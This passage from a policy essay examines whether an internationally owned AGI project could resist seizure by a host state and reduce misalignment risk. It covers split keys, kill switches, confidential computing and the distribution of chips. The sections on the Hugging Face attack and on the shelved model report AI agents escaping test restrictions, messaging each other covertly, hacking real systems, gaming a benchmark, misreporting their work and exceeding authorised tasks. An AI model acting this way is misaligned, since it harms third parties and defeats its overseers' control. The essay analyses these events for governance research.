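| Weights | Within hours, on any suitable chips | No, if they have another copy | Yes |
| Training code and data | After weeks or months, when the host has trained a new model | No, if they have another copy | Yes |
| Staff who know the methods | Over months, as they train new models or teach others | Partly, because colleagues elsewhere know much of the same | The host can quietly learn what they know |

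Seizing the chips would be the closest equivalent to seizing an atomic plant. The other members would lose the chips, and would know immediately because their connection would stop working.

The code and staff matter most to a host that wants to build the next model. Abecassis and colleagues note that AI laboratories protect their work mainly as trade secrets, because patents would reveal it. A host with only the weights could use and modify the model, but would find it harder to train a better one. Barnard and colleagues thought that giving a rival America's theoretical knowledge of the bomb might save the rival a year or so, or no significant time at all, because it would still lack practical experience (Atomic Archive). Training code is more useful than theory because it contains much of the practical experience gained from training earlier models.

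### A model that works the same day

In 1946 the consultants counted on a country needing a year or more after a seizure to build a militarily important number of bombs. A host that seized a running AI cluster might be able to use it immediately to find flaws in other countries' software or speed up AI research. With 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples, a model with 100 billion weights could in principle produce 200,000 answers per second, each 1,000 tokens long. Using the model to design and build weapons would take longer, so other countries would still have some time to respond.

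If a host state secretly copied a model's weights, the other members would have no warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry in about 75 minutes. If the project limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take 52 days. This limit would be a good defence against a hacker abroad, but the host's agents could walk into the building and copy the weights onto drives.

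### Control without soldiers

A host government may be able to shut down a model by legal order, without sending troops. The American order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person access to the model. This included foreigners who worked for Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The US Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

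A similar order to an American contractor could shut the other founders' engineers out of an international project without moving any chips. The order might also apply to data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building a data centre at home does not guarantee control if a foreign company runs it. If an American company operated the project's German site, Washington would have some power over it too.

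### Switches that stop the chips

MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's computing in the United States and spread the rest among the other founders. He expects this to make the project more attractive to the US government, and thinks electricity would be cheaper and easier to expand in the United States. He also proposes two safeguards in case the United States took full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI (Forethought).

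The first is a set of shutdown switches that leaders of all the founding members could use. *Taking control* had also proposed a switch, but the international body would hold it, and it was meant for emergencies caused by AI. If that body worked in the host country, the host could take the switch by seizing the building.

If a founder has to send a signal to switch off the chips, the host can prevent this by disconnecting them first. If the chips instead stop whenever they fail to receive regular approval from abroad, disconnecting them would only stop them, so the host would have to tamper with the hardware to keep them running. But then a network failure would also stop the project. And if any one founder could stop the chips by withholding approval, a founder such as New Zealand could halt a training run that everyone else wanted, which the project's voting rules would not let it do.

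In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill admits that the United States might plausibly refuse such switches. He suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time. For this to work, the allies would need to own chips on American soil and be able to destroy them before the host could stop them. If each founder owned only the chips on its own territory, the allies could destroy only the half outside the United States, which would leave the Americans with the only working half.

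If the host had already copied the weights, an off switch would not stop it from running the model on chips outside the project. The United States has far more of those chips than any other country.

### Six shares out of nine

The second safeguard is to encrypt the weights so that six of the nine founders must agree to unlock them. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. The project would probably split the key, which is short, and let each founder store a complete encrypted copy of the weights.

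A smaller case shows how the method works. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three founders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the founders the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two founders can draw the line through their points and read off the key, 7, where x = 0. One founder alone has a single point, and lines through it can cross x = 0 at any height. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a share gives no hint at all.)

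For six of nine, the computer uses a curve with five random coefficients instead of one:

y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Six points determine the curve, and five are consistent with every possible key. A spy would have to steal six shares, while the founders could lose three and still recover the key. The United States would hold one share, however many votes it had, so it would need five allies to unlock the weights. The nine founders can form 84 groups of six, 28 of them without the United States, so the allies could unlock a stored model after an American seizure and run it on the chips in their own countries.

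Secret sharing protects a model's weights in storage, but a host that seized a working cluster might find them already in usable form. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for a frontier model, so the chips need the usable weights whenever the model is training or running. Training changes every weight at every step and may last months, and a widely used model runs day and night.

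The project could prevent a host from taking the whole model by splitting it between countries. Half of its layers might run in the United States and half in Britain. For each new token, the sites would have to send intermediate results across the Atlantic and back, which takes about 70 milliseconds, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take at least 70 seconds. That delay is tolerable for some research but not for most customers. A host with half the weights could probably also train the missing half more cheaply than a whole model.

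### Chips that hide the weights from their operator

Confidential Computing, the chip feature that could protect secrets during inspections, could also hide the weights from a host state. The chip sends a signed report of the software it has loaded. The founders' computers release the decryption key only if the report matches software the founders have approved. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area.

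This technology has improved quickly. Nvidia's H100 encrypted data on its way to the processor but left the chip's own memory and the links between chips unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell chips also protect the weights in memory and between chips. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) claims that such chips even allow large-scale training on machines with untrusted owners.

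Hardware protections cannot be relied on when a state houses the machines. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that designers have given up resistance to physical attack for speed, so users must still trust whoever houses the machines. Intel (2025) says its protections are not meant to stop some physical attacks, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic. A host government has the building, laboratories and plenty of time. It might need only one server, which it could remove on the pretext of repair while the rest of the cluster kept running.

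The signed reports ultimately depend on the manufacturers' own keys. Nvidia and Intel are American companies, so the United States might also gain access by ordering them to vouch for software that the other founders had never approved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that better engineering alone cannot remove such conflicts over sovereignty. The hardware would protect better against a host such as New Zealand, which cannot give orders to Nvidia and would find a physical attack harder.

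The project would need the host's security services to protect it from foreign spies, so it could not just keep them away. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also rates the risk of theft as very high, and rejects a joint American and Chinese project as neither feasible nor desirable. The host government would therefore be best placed both to guard the weights and to take them. Foreign guards working alongside the host's could make secret copying harder, but they could not resist an open seizure.

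### What a balance of computing would require

The 1946 remedy for seizure was to spread plants among countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others could seize those on theirs. AI computing is very unevenly spread. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. In October 2025 the known clusters had computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. The true totals are probably much higher, but the proportions seem to have changed little, since Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share at about 90 per cent in August 2026.

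A balance would have to include chips outside the project, because a host could use those too. Call the world's existing computing 100 units, and suppose an international project adds new chips, half in the United States and half in allied countries. The table shows what each side would have if every host seized the chips on its territory. The figure for America's allies includes all existing computing that is neither American nor Chinese, which overstates their share.

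| Units the project adds | United States | Allies | Allies and China together | American lead over the allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 10 | 25 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 40 | 95 | 30 | 45 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 200 | 175 | 110 | 125 | 1.6 to 1 |

Even a project twice the size of all existing AI computing capacity would leave the United States well ahead. If the project put all its new chips in allied countries, they would need 65 units to match the United States. The United States already has 75 units, so bringing China and the European Union to the same level would mean adding 60 in China and 70 in Europe, which would more than double the world's total. The United States would be very unlikely to agree to that while it restricts chip sales to China.

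The allies could also refuse to supply chips, or what is needed to make them, to a country that seized the project. MacAskill's list of founders includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they are essential to the chip supply. The threat of a cutoff might deter the United States from seizing the project, but a cutoff would work slowly because the chips already there would keep running.

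Weights are much easier to distribute evenly among the founders than chips, because a copy costs almost nothing. If every founder kept a full working copy, a seizure would not give anyone sole possession of the model. But thieves would have nine targets. If each copy had a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 17 per cent. Encrypted copies with a split key are a better compromise, as long as the founders update them often and enough allies would agree to unlock them.

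### Would inspection avoid the problem?

Under inspection alone, a host state would have no international cluster to seize, because the data centres would be in national hands from the start. A government that wanted full control would only have to expel the inspectors, and it might be able to copy a company's weights without doing even that. The consultants rejected inspection of national atomic plants partly because it left the dangerous work to rival nations (Atomic Archive).

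A limit on training would delay the host, because it would have no powerful new model to take and would have to train one first. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 290 days on 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples, close to the year that the consultants counted on. But if the United States could link all the computing in its known clusters, the same run would take about 27 days. Inspection without a limit would not create this delay, because the companies would already have trained the models.

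If the United States seized an international cluster on its territory, its allies could be better off under joint ownership than under inspection. They could keep using the model if they had chips on their own territory, a recent encrypted copy of the weights and enough shares of the key to decrypt it. If they had only inspected American companies, they would have no model to use. The case for ownership is weaker where the host has little computing of its own. Seizing the cluster could give such a country a frontier model that it could not have built, much as seizing an atomic plant would have given its host a head start towards a bomb.

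## Whether international ownership addresses misalignment

Split keys and a geographic balance of chips are meant to stop one government from taking an AI system from the others. They don't address misalignment, because a system with aims its developers never intended is dangerous no matter who controls it.

In 1946, Barnard and colleagues concluded that the dangerous stages of atomic energy would be "far less dangerous" if an international organisation carried them out instead of competing nations, because this would end the rivalry (text published by Atomic Archive). This is convincing for plutonium, which has no equivalent of misalignment. Six kilograms in a store stay there until somebody decides to make a bomb, so the danger depends mostly on the intentions of whoever controls the store.

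With AI, some of the danger may come from the system itself. Scher and colleagues note that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a chosen goal, or be certain how it will act in situations unlike its training. Transferring the weights to an international body would not change them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which considers a single project run by the US government, accepts that powerful, uncontrolled AI could be extremely dangerous wherever people build it. Ownership can therefore help only by changing how quickly and carefully people build the system.

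### What a monopoly could do with more time

A developer without rivals can slow down, test its models and stop if the results are bad. According to Forethought, MacAskill thinks a project would benefit greatly from being able to pause occasionally, even if only for a few months.

He wants most of this extra time to come late. In a footnote to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he predicts that far more work will go into safety once AI systems can do the research. He thinks people could control systems of roughly human ability, or pay them as they pay human workers, even if the systems were not perfectly aligned. The very large training runs he wants would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that to get a lead big enough for the project to pause and resume. This would be a bad trade if the first AI systems able to do research were already too dangerous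 to use, as Scher and colleagues fear.

The project might also fail to get the lead. Davidson and Hadshar's *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that merging western projects could prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal model weights. A pause might become politically harder, because governments would have justified the merger partly as a way to beat China. Teams inside the project could still race one another.

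Competition can also make developers more careful. Davidson and Hadshar point out that rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research and offer safer products to customers who want them. They tentatively conclude that centralising development would not significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. This conclusion applies less well to a project that included China, because including China would remove the most important race. However, China seems unlikely to join on the terms MacAskill offers.

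### Why Scher and colleagues prefer a halt

Scher and colleagues reject a joint project because they think nobody, including "regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI. As evidence, they cite easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still get round the restrictions on current models, and the models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. An international laboratory would have to start from the same methods, so they think the only acceptable course is to halt development until researchers have better ones.

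They agree with MacAskill that a race leaves too little time. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years.

Much of the disagreement is about when a joint project should start. MacAskill would start before anyone had solved alignment and rely on the project to slow down when necessary. Scher and colleagues would first want a research field with years of success on alignment problems and established agreement that its methods work. They mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for ending the halt.

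Their argument shows that international ownership is not enough, but it does not rule out an international owner that halts training. A project with a monopoly could stop whenever its members chose. But they would have to decide not to finish AGI after spending perhaps $1 trillion on one training run. Under a treaty that had already halted training, anyone who wanted to resume would have to persuade the others, which is an advantage when nobody can measure the risk well.

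MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind competitors, and that incompetence could lead to an AI takeover. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) acknowledge that government leadership might increase the risk of takeover if governments handled misalignment less competently than companies. They also think that project designs differ less in how well they avoid misalignment than in how likely they are to become autocracies.

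This suggests that any reduction in misalignment from MacAskill's proposal would come from the monopoly, and a purely American monopoly could have the same effect. Putting several governments in charge mainly guards against dictatorship. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the whole proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment.

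### Four projects or one

An example with invented numbers shows when fewer projects would help. Suppose that each project has a 10 per cent chance of building a misaligned system that escapes control, and that one such failure anywhere would be a catastrophe. If four rival projects fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent

With only one project, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent. Adding projects raises that chance if their failures are independent, but rival developers use similar methods, so their failures may not be. If they all use the same method, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being fatally flawed, either every project fails or none does, and the chance of a catastrophe stays at 10 per cent however many projects there are.

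The middle row of the table assumes a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw, plus enough separate risk to bring each project's total to 10 per cent.

| Source of failure | Four projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes | 34% | 10% |
| A mixture of shared and separate flaws | 23% | 10% |
| One flaw in a shared method | 10% | 10% |

MacAskill worries that an international project might be run incompetently. If that raised its risk to 20 per cent, the project would still be safer than four rivals in the first two rows, but twice as dangerous as them in the last row.

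When all the projects share a flawed method, more time to fix it reduces the risk, but merging the projects does not by itself. If several more years of research halved the chance of a fatal flaw, the risk would fall from 10 to 5 per cent, whether there were one project or four. A monopoly might provide those years, but so might a treaty that made all four projects wait.

A single project that trained four models in succession, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of failure, would have the same 34 per cent chance of at least one failure as four rivals that trained one each. A merger therefore reduces the risk from separate mistakes only if it leads to fewer or safer training runs.

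Regulation could reduce the risk without a merger. Regulators would have to cut the risk of each of four independent projects to about 2.6 per cent to make them together as safe as a single project with a 10 per cent risk. That would be hard while evaluators still struggle to predict how a model will behave outside their tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents working on separate tasks bypassed the restrictions and exchanged messages through an internal software service. They then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research network, mostly to find a way to pass the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity.

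OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents had already found the expected answer by cheating. But they had read a public description of the test that included a further check on how a model had found the answer, and they kept trying to pass that check. OpenAI's own version of the test did not include it, so the extra hacking could not improve their scores. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as probably unauthorised and continued, while others refused to take part.

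This looks like a technical failure that an internationally owned laboratory could easily repeat if it used the same training methods. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. It had also accidentally rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the training environment and to exchange unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

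The company also handled the early warnings badly. In May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the software service they had been using for messages. The leaders in charge of the response did not understand why the messages mattered, and OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing. The kind of bureaucracy MacAskill fears can evidently cause trouble in a private company too. A project run by nine governments and their contractors might have even more places where a warning could be missed.

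The attack is weaker evidence about race pressure. OpenAI had not applied its monitors of the models' reasoning to these tests, though it found afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. A company in a race has a reason to avoid using that much computing on monitoring. But OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had reduced other safeguards to see what the models could do. It did not blame competition, though a company might be reluctant to admit that competition played a part.

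Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, but the causes were not all the same. Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access, while OpenAI's agents had to find a way out of their test environment. The incidents therefore may not mean that developers share a flawed method.

### The pauses and the shelved model

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it improved security and monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back a large training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

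A company can therefore pause without a monopoly, at least briefly, but its competitors don't have to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made one unnecessary. In February 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

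Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. An international monopoly could relieve the market pressures, but it would find alignment just as hard to verify. Freedman also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If so, competition for staff gave OpenAI a reason to be careful, which supports Davidson and Hadshar's point about the benefits of rivalry.

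On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline escaped its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. This was much faster than its response in the summer. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had added more safeguards. The extra work since July had made an escape easier to catch but had not prevented one.

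At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off. The model was less inclined to give up on difficult work, but Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between this persistence and avoiding unsafe or unauthorised behaviour.

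An international project would face this trade-off because its members would also want an AI that finishes difficult work. The newer model's greater deceptiveness also suggests that alignment does not automatically improve with ability. One model is limited evidence, but the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had released, was similarly more likely than two earlier models to attack software suppliers without permission.

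The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that competition does not always force a company to release a model it considers unsafe. But shelving a release protects only against risks to and from customers. The model behind most of the July attack had never been on sale, so an owner that wanted to avoid risks from unreleased models would sometimes have to stop training and testing too.

### The owner as its own regulator

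OpenAI decided for itself when its work was safe enough to resume, and in August it was also rewriting the framework it uses for such decisions. An international monopoly would have a similar conflict of interest if the same body built the AI and judged its safety.

Barnard and colleagues deliberately gave the Atomic Development Authority both jobs, so that it would recognise new dangers and keep good scientists.

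The United States tried a version of this combination at home when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics came to believe that the commission put promotion first. In hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from its own laboratories questioned its standards for emergency cooling, which is meant to keep a reactor's fuel from melting if the normal cooling fails.

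Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons production. The separation helped, but after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulators.

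The government's own weapons plants are a closer parallel to an international AI project, because the same organisation owned them and set most of their safety rules. The new regulator had no authority over most of these plants, and the agencies responsible for them continued to supervise themselves despite serious contamination at sites such as Hanford. Congress did not create an independent safety board for them until 1988, and the board could only make recommendations.

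An international AI monopoly might be harder to check than those plants were. Davidson and Hadshar note that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. The project's staff might have less to gain financially from a quick release than a company's shareholders, but their careers and budgets would still depend on success.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid training of new models. Before each major stage, developers would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and staff could object anonymously through a representative. In an international project, the treaty would have to give the board its powers and prevent member governments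 from dismissing it for refusing a training run.

The board would also need experts who did not depend on the project for their next job. Today, non-profits provide some of that expertise. METR and Redwood Research, for example, ran their own investigation of alignment problems in the July attack. An international monopoly would have to keep paying for such groups and give them access to its models.

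The consultants were right that a regulator needs to understand the technology, but a regulator can do that without promoting the technology. The 1974 law gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office for this reason. A separate AI regulator would probably need researchers and enough chips to run its own experiments. But experiments that involved training powerful models would need an exemption from the monopoly and would carry some of the same risk.
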